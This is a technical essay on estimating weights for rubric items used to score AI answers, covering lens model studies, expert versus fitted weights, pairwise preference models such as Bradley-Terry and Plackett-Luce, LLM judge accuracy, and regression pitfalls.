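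Robyn Dawes found a similar pattern in a 1971 study of graduate admissions. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, and a model of the committee's ratings correlated .25. His 1979 article, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college did better, at .48. All of these figures cover only students the committee admitted, which probably makes the committee look worse than it was, because nobody could check its rejections.

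The formula that scored .48 ignores the committee's opinions, yet it beat the one built from them, so the committee's weights may have contributed very little to the model's success. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) argues that even linear models with random weights do better than real judges. He assumes that higher scores on every predictor point towards a better outcome, so the signs of the weights are already right. Showing that a model of an expert beats the expert therefore doesn't show that the expert's weights are worth using.

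*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled five decades of lens model studies, covering 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) On average, people's judgements correlated .55 with the outcome, and models of those judgements correlated .64 with it, but the results differed greatly between novices and experts.

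| Judges | Tasks | Judges' accuracy | Models' accuracy | $C$ | Models' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | .56 | .67 | .03 | .11 |
| Some training | 29 | .59 | .61 | .09 | .05 |
| Experts | 27 | .49 | .51 | .17 | .01 |

(The last column is the average difference as Karelaia and Hogarth report it, which isn't always the difference between the two averages.)

For experts, the advantage is only .01, and even that may be an overestimate, because Karelaia and Hogarth computed the models' accuracy from $G$ and $R_e$ and not from predictions of new cases. Kuncel and colleagues took from this review the claim that expert judgements contain little valid insight beyond a linear formula. That claim holds for the studies as a whole, most of which put novices in laboratories, but it holds less well for experts, whose average $C$ was .17.

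Other results in the review suggest that the gain for rubrics will be at the lower end. Models had an advantage of .10 when researchers gave people the predictors' values, but only .05 when people had to work out the values themselves, as experts do when they read a whole answer. $G$ averaged .88 in tasks with two or three predictors and .71 in tasks with more, and most rubrics have more than three items. $G$ was also lower when each predictor outweighed all the lesser ones combined (.80) than when all counted equally (.91), so experts' overall ratings may be a poor guide to how much weight a safety item should have when it should dominate the rubric.

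These averages are rough. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* points out that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error and similar problems, which may have distorted the comparisons between kinds of study.

### Stated and implied weights

A developer could ask the expert how much each item matters instead of running a regression. These stated weights often differ from the implied weights, which a regression estimates from the expert's ratings. Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review of the early research found that people overestimate how much they rely on minor factors and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones.

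People may nevertheless know their own policies better than they can describe them. Reilly and Doherty, in *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies* (1992), found that many people could pick out their own implied weights from a set that included other people's. Regression can also create a false disagreement between stated and implied weights, because when two items nearly always occur together, it may assign most of the weight to either one.

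When an expert's stated weights differ from the weights her ratings imply, it is worth showing her the difference, because either set may be the better one. Suppose a doctor says that emergency advice should count 5 and plain language 2, but her ratings imply 3 and 3. She might realize that good prose had swayed her ratings, in which case the rubric should use her stated weights. Or she might remember patients who ignored correct advice because they couldn't follow it, and decide that the implied weights are better.

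In *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007) studied e-rater, a program that scores essays from measured features of the writing. They compared weights fitted to human graders' scores with weights set by two committees of writing experts. The committees' initial weights were very similar. One committee then saw the fitted weights before settling on its final ones, and the other didn't. The informed committee's weights mostly produced scores much like those from the fitted weights, while the other committee's produced consistently different ones. Ben-Simon and Bennett suggest that experts start from the fitted weights and adjust them only somewhat. This is reasonable advice if the aim is to match human graders. But the fitted weights were chosen to match those graders, so comparing how well each set does so can't establish whether the committee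 that hadn't seen them had a better idea of good writing.

In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated weights improve an automated grader. They asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each of five parts of a thesis, 35 criteria in all. The supervisors' weights differed sharply from those built into RubiSCoT, an AI grading system. For example, the supervisors gave 16 percentage points less weight to how an introduction positions the thesis academically, and 15.5 points less to analytical synthesis in the literature review.

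Gursahaney and colleagues then had RubiSCoT grade 80 German-language theses and compared its marks for each part with the supervisors' marks. RubiSCoT's marks were off by an average of 11.18% with its original weights, 11.16% with weights from all 84 supervisors, and 10.85% with separate weights for four types of degree. Chance could easily explain this improvement. When two supervisors had marked the same thesis, their marks differed by only 4.44%.

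The stated weights may not have helped because the AI's scores for different criteria were too similar. If the AI gives the criteria in a chapter scores of 78, 80 and 82, every way of dividing 100% among them yields a mark between 78 and 82. No choice of weights can then match a supervisor's mark of 90. Gursahaney and colleagues suggest investigating the limited variation in the AI's scores, and that the AI may interpret the criteria differently from supervisors. The stated weights also came from an anonymous survey whose respondents weren't matched to the people who graded the theses. A regression of the graders' marks on the AI's criterion scores would have estimated the implied weights and, with a constant term, could also have corrected an AI grader that is uniformly too harsh. The experiment therefore shows that this set of stated weights didn't help, but leaves open whether other weights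 would.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined expert weights without using any ratings of answers. They took 60 rubrics written by people, half from GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, which covers work on a computer's command line. A panel of five voted on whether each item was essential, and Aich and colleagues turned the votes into a ratio:

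$$\text{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of panellists who called item $i$ essential and $N$ is the size of the panel. They then compared the order of the weights with the order of these ratios. The rank correlation averaged only 0.195 across the 48 rubrics for which they could calculate it. In the other 12, every item had the same ratio. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48, and Aich and colleagues conclude that these rubrics weight their items backwards.

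The "expert panel" in this study consisted of five personas that GPT-5.5 invented for each task, such as a cardiologist or a compliance officer, and a language model voted in those roles. These votes are opinions, as human votes would be, and we can't tell from a disagreement between two opinions which is wrong. The votes also don't measure how important an item is, because a yes-or-no vote on whether items are essential can't show that one essential item deserves less weight than another.

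The ten negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The rubrics averaged about 15 items, judging by how many Aich and colleagues added when they duplicated half of them. With that many items, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear negative by chance about a quarter of the time, or in 11 or 12 of the 48 rubrics. The results are therefore compatible with a weak positive relation in every rubric. More reassuringly, an average of 83.5% of a rubric's weight went to items that most of the panel considered essential.

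### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

Developers often collect preference labels instead of ratings, because many people find it easier to choose between two answers than to decide whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. Comparisons also remove differences in leniency. Suppose judge $j$ rates an answer by adding up the items, starting from a personal baseline $a_j$:

$$r_j(y) = a_j + \sum_{k} w_k \, v_k(y) + \varepsilon$$

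When the same judge compares answers A and B, the baseline cancels:

$$r_j(A) - r_j(B) = \sum_{k} w_k \, \big(v_k(A) - v_k(B)\big) + \varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B$$

With ratings, a developer has to estimate each judge's baseline or risk mistaking a harsh judge for a set of bad answers.

The price is that a preference label records only the sign of this difference. In the chest-pain example, only answer A met the item on emergency care, and only answer B met those on causes and medicines. If a judge with no random error prefers A, the label implies only that

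$$w_{\text{emergency}} > w_{\text{causes}} + w_{\text{medicines}}$$

If the same judge then prefers an answer that meets every item except emergency care to one that meets only that item, the emergency weight must also be smaller than the other three combined. If those three are worth 3, 1 and 2, the two labels place the emergency weight between 4 and 6. Ratings of 7 and 6 for the first pair would have been enough to put it at 5, apart from error. Real judges contradict themselves, so the inequalities conflict, and methods such as the Bradley-Terry model assign each label a probability.

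Ratings also give more information than comparisons in some respects. A judge who rates four answers to the same question has implicitly compared six pairs, although some may tie. Comparisons between answers to the same question don't show whether both are good or both are dangerous, so weights fitted to them can be used to rank answers but not to set a pass mark.

The weights can depend on whether judges rate answers one at a time or compare them side by side. In an experiment by Hsee (1996), people said how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see an alternative. Similarly, a judge comparing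 two answers could easily notice an omission that they might miss when reading one alone, which would increase the implied weight of the rubric item it falls under. If users will see only one answer, it isn't clear that the side-by-side weight is the one to use.

Using comparisons removes the effect of experts' leniency, but not their disagreement about what matters. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, estimated how reviewers for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, turned their scores for contribution, soundness and presentation into an overall score. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the overall score. Kitch and Shah then replaced each reviewer's overall score with the one that the reviewers' collective policy would give for the same three scores. This would change nearly 16% of decisions under a simplified model of how the conference makes them.

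They treat a reviewer's departure from the collective policy as a bias. In the lens model, the same departure is a residual, which sometimes reflects insight. For example, a reviewer who scores a paper well on all three criteria but rejects it may have found a plagiarised proof. Kitch and Shah's software ranks reviews by how far they depart from the collective policy, and someone can read the extreme ones before overruling them. A developer who pools preference labels from many judges should review the extreme labels in the same way, because pooled weights can describe a compromise that no judge holds. If half the judges give emergency advice a weight of 6 and half give it 2, a fit to their combined ratings gives it about 4.

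### Lay and expert judges

Lay people and experts differ most on items that take knowledge to check. Someone without medical training usually can't tell whether an answer explains the causes of chest pain correctly, so correctness has little influence on which answer they prefer. A fit to lay preferences will therefore give correctness a small weight, even if a doctor scores the item accurately and the lay judges care a great deal about it. Easily visible qualities such as friendliness and tidy formatting will get more weight, as will agreement with the judge's own views.

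Lay judges are the better authority on some items, though. A cardiologist is a poor judge of whether a frightened relative would understand an answer, so for "uses plain language" it makes more sense to ask people like those who will read the answers. A developer can fit separate weights to each group's judgements and see where they differ before deciding whose judgement should count for which items. Averaging the two groups' judgements would hide these differences and give the most influence to whichever group supplied more labels, usually the cheaper one.

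The lens model studies give only limited support for preferring experts in general. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for differences between tasks, experts were more consistent than novices, but their weights did not match the outcome any better. However, many of the novices were learning artificial laboratory tasks, where medical or legal knowledge would not have helped.

A language model can also supply the overall judgements. Kitch and Shah compared how two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, turned scores for individual criteria into overall scores when reviewing papers. GPT-4o's way of combining scores was closer to the human reviewers' and more consistent. Consistency makes weights easier to estimate, but it leaves less random error for the fitted formula to remove. If an LLM judge overrates length in every comparison, a rubric fitted to its judgements will give extra weight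 to items that long answers tend to meet.

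## Preparing item scores that weights can be fitted to

Fitting weights requires a table with a row for each answer, a column for each item, and a column for the target. Many rubrics can't fill such a table because each applies to only one prompt. An item such as "warns that ibuprofen and blood thinners don't mix" may appear in only one rubric, so labels on other prompts can't be used to estimate its weight.

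HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example. 262 physicians wrote rubrics for its 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 items in total and a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the items carry between −10 and +10 points, and only 34 of them, with 30 different wordings, are "consensus" items shared across conversations. Physicians wrote the others for individual conversations.

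A developer with preference labels often has two answers and one label per prompt. That label gives one inequality, but a typical HealthBench rubric has 11 unknown weights. Hundreds of labelled answers to the same prompt would be enough to fit that prompt's weights, as they were for RiceChem's exam questions, but those weights would be no use for the next prompt.

### Making items or weights recur

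One remedy is to rewrite prompt-specific items as shared ones. *Health-SCORE* (2026) did this with HealthBench. Software grouped items with similar meanings, experts corrected the groups, and each group became one of 29 general items. For example, an item about preserving a patient's details and another about not inventing laboratory results both fell under avoiding unsupported claims. In *SibylSense* (2026), a language model generalises the items as it writes them, replacing names, numbers and facts with descriptions such as "required components". EcomWriteBench, a writing benchmark, has a shared pool of 37 abilities. A few thousand labels can be enough to estimate that many weights.

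General items depend more on the judge's knowledge, however. A judge needs to know which claims have support to apply "makes no unsupported claims", but can apply "gives the maximum daily dose as 4 grams" just by reading the answer. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this on 490 pairs of medical answers, each with one correct answer and one that contained a plausible error. In the most detailed rubrics they tested, 79% of the items concerned specific facts. When they removed the fact-checking items, the AUC on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The model that wrote those rubrics had seen reference information about the correct answers, so the test favoured specific items.

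A developer can also keep the specific items and share only their weights. Each item gets a type, such as safety, factual accuracy or style, and every item of type $t$ gets the same weight $u_t$:

$$s(y) = \sum_{t} u_t \sum_{k \in t} v_k(y)$$

The inner sum counts how many items of that type the answer meets, so the developer has only a few weights to fit, one per type. But all items of a type then count equally. In a medical rubric, the correct dose of a drug and the year of a guideline would get the same weight because both are facts. The developer can avoid this by multiplying each $v_k$ by the expert's points $p_k$ before adding. The fitted weights can then show that the experts overrate style in general, but they can't correct the points for a single item. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets multipliers of this kind by hand, for example a factor of 5 for actionability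 in decision-support tasks.

A network can predict each item's weight from the item's features, even for items it has never seen. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one with only 609 parameters. Its inputs are an item's type and the judge's scores for all the answers to the prompt, but not the item's text. An item's weight therefore depends on the whole set of answers, so the same answer can get a different total when the other answers change. The network also needs labelled data, and Fan and colleagues warn that such weights are prone to overfitting.

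### A reusable bank with global weights

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a shared pool of rubric items with a way of choosing items for each prompt. They started with about 36,600 preference labels from HelpSteer3, a public collection. For each pair of answers, a language model proposed two to six items on which the preferred answer did better. Merging and pruning these left a pool of 1,024.

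An LLM judge compared the answers on each item $i$, which gave a number $z_i$ between −1.25 and 1.25. The difference between pass and fail contributed −1, 0 or 1, and the judge's opinion of which answer was better on that item added or subtracted 0.25. The overall comparison of answers A and B to prompt $x$ is

$$F(x, A, B) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x) \, w_i \, z_i(x, A, B)$$

Here $w_i$ is the item's weight, which is never negative and is the same for every prompt, and $\alpha_i(x)$ measures how relevant the item is to this prompt. A small network computes $\alpha$ from the prompt's words and sets most values to zero. The fit chooses $\alpha$ and $w$ together to make $F$ positive whenever people preferred A. Sun and colleagues repeated the fit three times. Between rounds they found pairs with a small or negative $F$, had a model write plausible but worse answers to those prompts, and added items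 that distinguished the better answers from the worse ones.

RubricBench is a set of 1,147 pairs in which surface features often mislead judges. With six items from the bank, the judge agreed with 82.8% of the benchmark's labels, compared with 59.0% when it used rubrics it had written itself and 83.1% when it used rubrics written by people.

Most of this success seems to come from selecting a relevant item. The top-ranked item alone reached 81.5%, and a single item's weight can't change which answer wins. The weights' share is still hard to determine, because the global weight helped decide which item ranked first. Giving the six selected items equal weights lowered accuracy to 64.3%, probably because the less relevant items then outweighed the most relevant one. The improvement also depends on the test, since the bank averaged 87.2% on three broader benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the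 judge without any rubric.

Some of the bank's items are hardly reusable. One highly weighted item requires the probability of hitting exactly two shots, with the formula for four attempts. Of the 159 coding items, 118 concern format. The bank also has no item for whether an answer did what the user asked, so when a user wanted a self-introduction polished, the selected items favoured a list of suggestions over the polished text. The bank has only 33 safety items and reached 83.8% on safety, compared with 92.5% for human-written rubrics.

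### Why a weight's effect depends on the judge

Sun and colleagues also tried their bank, without refitting it, on four other judges. Accuracy ranged from 77.4% to 82.4%. Judges differ in how sharply they separate answers that meet an item from answers that don't, and one judge can separate them well on some items and badly on others. Fan and colleagues call the size of this separation the gain. If $D_k$ is the judge's score on item $k$, and $Y_k$ is 1 when the answer really meets the item and 0 otherwise, the gain is

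$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid Y_k = 1] - E[D_k \mid Y_k = 0]$$

Any score can then be written as

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $a_k$ is the judge's mean score for answers that don't meet the item. The residual $\varepsilon_k$ is the amount by which this particular score differs from the judge's mean for answers with the same $Y_k$. Meeting the item adds $w_k \Delta_k$ to the total on average, so this product is the item's effective weight.

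Suppose a judge gives credit for emergency advice to 90% of the answers that contain it and 10% of those that don't, a difference, or gain, of 0.8. Wrong explanations of chest pain can sound convincing, so the judge credits 85% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones, a gain of 0.25. Multiplying expert weights of 5 and 3 by these gains produces effective weights of 4 and 0.75. Fan and colleagues found similar variation in gains on PointRubric, a dataset with true labels for every item. With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains of yes-or-no scores averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

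#### Splitting a score difference into three parts

Most of Fan and colleagues' analysis uses equal weights. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the numbers of items that answers A and B really meet, $K$ the number of items and $\bar{\Delta}$ the average gain. The difference between the two rewards is exactly

$$R_A - R_B = \frac{\bar{\Delta}(S_A - S_B)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})(Y_{Ak} - Y_{Bk}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\varepsilon_{Ak} - \varepsilon_{Bk})$$

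The leading term favours the answer that meets more items. The middle term comes from unequal gains and favours the answer that meets the high-gain items. The last term contains the residuals.

Suppose three items have gains of 2, 2 and 8, averaging 4, and answer A meets the first two while B meets only the third. The leading term is 4/3 in A's favour, but the middle term is −8/3, so without residuals B wins by 4/3 despite meeting fewer items. If A had instead met the high-gain item and one other, and B only the remaining item, the unequal gains would have widened A's lead. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when the middle term favoured the better answer, and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

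#### Why equalising the gains makes rankings worse

Replacing each score with $(D_k - a_k)/\Delta_k$ gives every item a gain of 1, which seems a natural way to remove the imbalance. Fan and colleagues did this with the true labels and measured the share of exact rankings, meaning groups of answers in which every pair is in the right order. The raw scores in the table are the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", and the probabilities are the same scores converted to a range from 0 to 1. RubricHub-6 is a model-labelled set of prompts, each with 16 items and six answers.

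| Judge and data | Raw scores, before and after | Probabilities, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% → 70.26% | 74.58% → 71.70% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% → 12.39% | 13.45% → 12.57% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% → 79.14% | 85.13% → 82.49% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% → 21.95% | 36.11% → 30.62% |

Equalising lowers accuracy because it also divides the residuals by the gain. A residual of 1 becomes 0.125 on an item with a gain of 8, but 2 on an item with a gain of 0.5. The items that the judge scores least accurately therefore add the most noise.

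The drops for raw scores probably overstate this effect. Fan and colleagues estimated the gains separately for each group of answers, and left an item's scores unchanged if all the answers in the group met it or none did. Raw scores for such items stayed on their original scale, where gains averaged about 22, while the rescaled items had a gain of 1. Noise on the unchanged items could therefore outweigh everything else. Probabilities largely avoid this mismatch, but equalising still lowered their exact rankings by 0.9 to 5.5 points.

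Regression doesn't equalise gains either. For an item that is unrelated to the others, least squares on the judge's scores gives the weight

$$w = \beta \, \frac{\Delta \, \theta(1-\theta)}{\Delta^2 \, \theta(1-\theta) + \sigma^2}$$

where $\beta$ is how much really meeting the item adds to the target, $\theta$ the share of answers that meet it and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the residual. Without noise, this is $\beta/\Delta$, the same as equalising. As noise increases, the weight shrinks. In the chest-pain example, equalising would change the weights of 5 and 3 to 6.25 and 12. If half the answers meet each item and the target really counts them 5 and 3, regression gives 4.0 and 0.9. A low fitted weight can therefore mean that the judge scores an item badly, not that the item is unimportant. It also means that a developer who changes the judge should fit the weights again.

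Fan and colleagues' own remedy is to limit extreme scores. For each prompt, they split the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and clip any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. Clipping raised exact rankings in all four settings, by 0.5 to 5.1 points over raw scores. Nearly all of the gain came from the upper limit, since clipping only from above gave 1,004 exact rankings out of 1,964, compared with 1,007 for clipping on both sides. As a training reward, clipped scores raised Mistral-7B's result on WritingBench from 43.3 to 52.2, while raw scores raised it to 45.8. Converting scores to yes or no is much cruder and causes many ties. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, it cut exact rankings from 75.30% to 31.41%.

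#### Equal, official and learned weights

Fan and colleagues then compared equal weights with PointRubric's official weights (3 for "hard" items and 1 for "soft" ones) and with weights from their small network. The table gives the percentage of exact rankings on the test data. In the row for wins and losses, a statistical model turns each item's scores into comparisons between answers before they are averaged.

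| Item scores | Mistral: equal | official | learned | Qwen: equal | official | learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.82 | 75.82 | 76.20 | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| Yes or no | 30.71 | 32.05 | 32.82 | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
| Probabilities | 74.47 | 74.47 | 75.05 | 81.38 | 80.42 | 81.96 |
| Wins and losses | 70.63 | 70.25 | 72.17 | 78.69 | 79.08 | 79.08 |
| Clipped | 80.23 | 79.85 | 81.65 | 81.00 | 81.38 | 82.92 |

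The official weights did better than equal weights in four of the ten settings and worse in four. The learned weights did better than equal weights in nine, although some of the margins are tiny. The percentages imply about 520 groups of answers, so an improvement of 0.38 percentage points corresponds to two groups.

In this comparison, Fan and colleagues computed the true ranking by applying the official weights to the true labels, so with a perfect judge those weights would have ranked every group correctly. The learned weights can't have captured importance better than the weights that define the right answer, so they must have improved the rankings by compensating for the judge's errors. In the paper's other ranking tests, the true order depends only on how many items an answer meets, which makes equal weights correct by construction. Neither kind of test compares the weights with what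 people value or with what happens after someone uses an answer.

### Overlapping items

Overlap between items makes their fitted weights unstable. If two items always get the same score, the data determine only the sum of their weights, so weights of 3 and 3 fit as well as 7 and −1. If the two items' scores have a correlation of $r$, the sampling variance of each weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-r^2)$, which is about 10 when $r = 0.95$.

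Item scores can be correlated even when the items are written not to overlap. For *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, a consultant with over 15 years of experience revised a rubric to make its five items mutually exclusive. Across 210 graded reports, the average correlation between items was still about 0.60, ranging from 0.45 (accurate data and good format) to 0.74 (accurate data and correct execution). If every pair correlated at 0.60, each weight would have about twice the sampling variance it would have with uncorrelated items, so equally precise weights would require about twice as many reports. Some of the correlation may come from the grading, since one expert scored all five items of each report and a bad impression from one item can lower the scores on the others.

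The simplest solution is to merge items that reward the same thing. Sun and colleagues automated part of this by penalising the selection of items with similar wording, and removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 81.1%. But wording is an imperfect guide. "Recommends surgery" and "recommends against surgery" reward opposite things despite sharing most of their words, and "cites a guideline" and "names its source" may nearly always be met together even though they share no words. A developer should therefore also check which item scores correlate. If two correlated items are worth keeping apart, their combined weight is safer to interpret than either weight alone.

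### Items that almost never vary

An item that 99% of answers meet is almost as uninformative for fitting weights as one that all answers meet. Other things being equal, the sampling variance of its weight is about 25 times that for an item that half the answers meet. If only two answers in the data recommend a dangerous dose and both lose their comparisons, the penalty may have no finite best value in a logistic model of preferences, because making it larger keeps improving the fit.

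Chen and colleagues handle such extremes with a model from educational testing, which treats AI systems as exam candidates and rubric items as questions. A prior keeps the estimates moderate, so an item that happens to separate the systems perfectly doesn't dominate. The method leaves out items on which all systems get the same score, since it treats them as having no information, and weights the rest in proportion to their information.

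That makes sense for ranking a fixed set of systems with few items, but an item that doesn't help to rank them can still be important. If every current model warns against a dangerous dose, the item can't distinguish between them, yet removing it from a reward would let a model in training drop the warning without losing any points. For rare but serious faults, a developer can keep the expert's weight or create answers that contain the fault. Farrow and colleagues had a language model insert one known error into an otherwise unchanged medical answer. Clinicians checked 117 such pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Experts could rate pairs like these to show how heavily each fault should count.

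### Items that don't apply

The item "Asks which medicines the parent takes" does not apply if the user has already listed them, but a judge that must answer yes or no will probably record a failure. This is harmless when comparing two answers to the same prompt if both get the same score. But in a regression on ratings from many prompts, the item's weight will partly reflect how users phrase their questions. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an extreme case in RiceChem, where ungraded items were stored as failures, so some answers have full marks but every item marked false. In a regression with a constant term, these answers would have counted as evidence that an answer can earn full marks without meeting any item.

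Faults can cause the opposite problem, where an answer gets credit for avoiding a fault it had no chance to commit. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), an answer scores 1 on a negative item if it avoids the fault. This recoding lets every weight be positive and doesn't change the order of answers to one prompt, because $-wv$ and $w(1-v)$ differ only by the constant $w$. But a refusal, which gives no doses at all, then earns the points for every item about wrong doses.

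It therefore helps to write down when each item applies, as *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) does for items learned from experts' comments, and to let the judge answer "not applicable". If the prompt alone determines whether an item applies, the developer can leave inapplicable items out of both the score and the maximum possible score. If it depends on the answer, leaving the item out can reward evasion, because an answer that recommends no drug isn't scored on dosing. The developer can instead add a column to the regression that records whether the item applied. The regression then estimates separate weights for recommending a drug and for giving the right dose.

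## Estimating the weights

Once the table of item scores is ready, finding the weights is a regression problem. The kind of target determines which regression to use and what the weights mean.

### Ratings, successes and failures

When the target is a rating, least squares finds the constant $a$ and the weights that minimise the squared errors over $n$ answers:

$$\min_{a,\,w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( r_i - a - \sum_{k} w_k \, v_k(y_i) \Big)^2$$

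Here $r_i$ is the rating of answer $y_i$, and the weights are in rating points. If an emergency warning gets a weight of 1.5 and ratings are on a ten-point scale, experts rate answers with the warning 1.5 points higher on average than answers that lack it but score the same on every other item.

A weighted sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it can't serve directly as a probability of success. Logistic regression passes it through the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and minimises the log loss:

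$$p_i = \sigma\Big(a + \sum_k w_k v_k(y_i)\Big), \qquad \min_{a,\,w} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, o_i \log p_i + (1-o_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

where $o_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened. A weight is now a change in log odds, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A weight of 1.39 multiplies the odds by $e^{1.39}$, or 4. This raises a 50% chance of success to 80%, but a 90% chance only to 97%.

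### Preference labels and the Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the usual model for paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how likely each competitor is to win. In a rubric, the strength of an answer is its rubric score, so the model has one unknown per item and not one per answer:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s(A) - s(B)\big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \,\big[v_k(A) - v_k(B)\big]\Big)$$

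If $A_i$ is the answer that the judge preferred in pair $i$ and $B_i$ the other one, the fit minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \,\big[v_k(A_i) - v_k(B_i)\big]\Big)$$

This is a logistic regression on differences in item scores. It has no constant, because swapping the two answers should reverse the prediction. But if the developer recorded which answer each judge saw first, they can add a constant for that position to measure any tendency to favour the first answer.

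Suppose a rubric for medical advice was written with 5 points each for a correct diagnosis and an emergency warning, 2 for citing a source and 1 for a kind tone. For each item, a developer collects 50 labelled pairs of answers that differ only on that item. The item's estimated weight is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. The answer with the correct diagnosis wins 45 times and loses 5, so the weight for that item is $\ln(45/5)$, or 2.20.

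| Item | Expert points | Wins out of 50 | Fitted weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 5 | 45 (90%) | 2.20 | 1.27 to 3.12 |
| Emergency warning | 5 | 40 (80%) | 1.39 | 0.69 to 2.08 |
| Cites a source | 2 | 30 (60%) | 0.41 | −0.16 to 0.97 |
| Kind tone | 1 | 35 (70%) | 0.85 | 0.24 to 1.45 |

The intervals use the standard error $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $n$ is 50 and $p$ is the share of wins.

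Tone gets twice the weight of source, although the experts gave it half as many points as source. The intervals for the two weights overlap widely, but this doesn't rule out a reliable difference, so the difference needs its own interval. The estimated difference is 0.44, with an interval from −0.39 to 1.27. Since this interval includes zero, the labels don't prove that the experts had the order wrong.

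The fitted weights and the expert points are in different units. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that the score difference contains logistic random error with a scale of 1. The weights are therefore measured in units of the judges' random error. If the judges' errors doubled in size, every weight would halve, but the ranking of answers would stay the same. To compare the two sets, the developer can rescale the 13 expert points to the fitted total of 4.84, which turns 5, 5, 2 and 1 into 1.86, 1.86, 0.74 and 0.37.

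The model also predicts preferences for pairs that nobody has labelled. Suppose one answer has only the correct diagnosis, and the other has only the warning and a source. The difference is 2.20 − 1.39 − 0.41, or about 0.41, so the first answer should win 60% of the time. It would lose 5 to 7 under the expert points.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the model: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between two scores matters, and the labels are independent of each other. In practice, labels are often not independent. If one doctor supplies all 50 labels on tone, they all reflect that doctor's taste, and the interval in the table is too narrow for doctors in general. The developer can get a more realistic interval by repeatedly sampling judges or prompts at random, keeping all the labels from each one, and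 refitting the weights each time.

### Rankings and margins

Judges can also rank several answers at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the judge picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of each choice is proportional to $e^{s}$, so the probability of a whole ranking of $m$ answers is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m) = \prod_{j=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{s(y_j)}}{\sum_{l=j}^{m} e^{s(y_l)}}$$

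The fit maximises the product of these probabilities over all rankings. When each ranking contains only two answers, the ranking model is the Bradley-Terry model, and the weights have the same meaning in both.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used the Plackett-Luce model to fit 89 weights for items drawn from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. A language model ranked the answers exactly as the formula assumes, by repeatedly picking the one that best followed the constitution from those that remained. For each of the three models they studied, they had about 800 rankings of two to nine answers, which amount to about 3,200 choices, or 36 per weight.

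Hinge loss does without probabilities. It charges nothing for a pair once the preferred answer leads by a margin of 1, and otherwise charges the shortfall:

$$\min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_k w_k \,\big[v_k(A_i) - v_k(B_i)\big]\Big)$$

OpenAI used this loss in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), where written rules determined which answer was better, so the labels contained no disagreement between judges. With noisy labels, hinge loss can discard the differences between the items' win rates, which a developer wants to know. In the four-item example, it gives every item a weight of 1, because for any win rate above 50% the total loss keeps falling until the lead reaches the margin. Pairs that differ on several items would separate the weights better.

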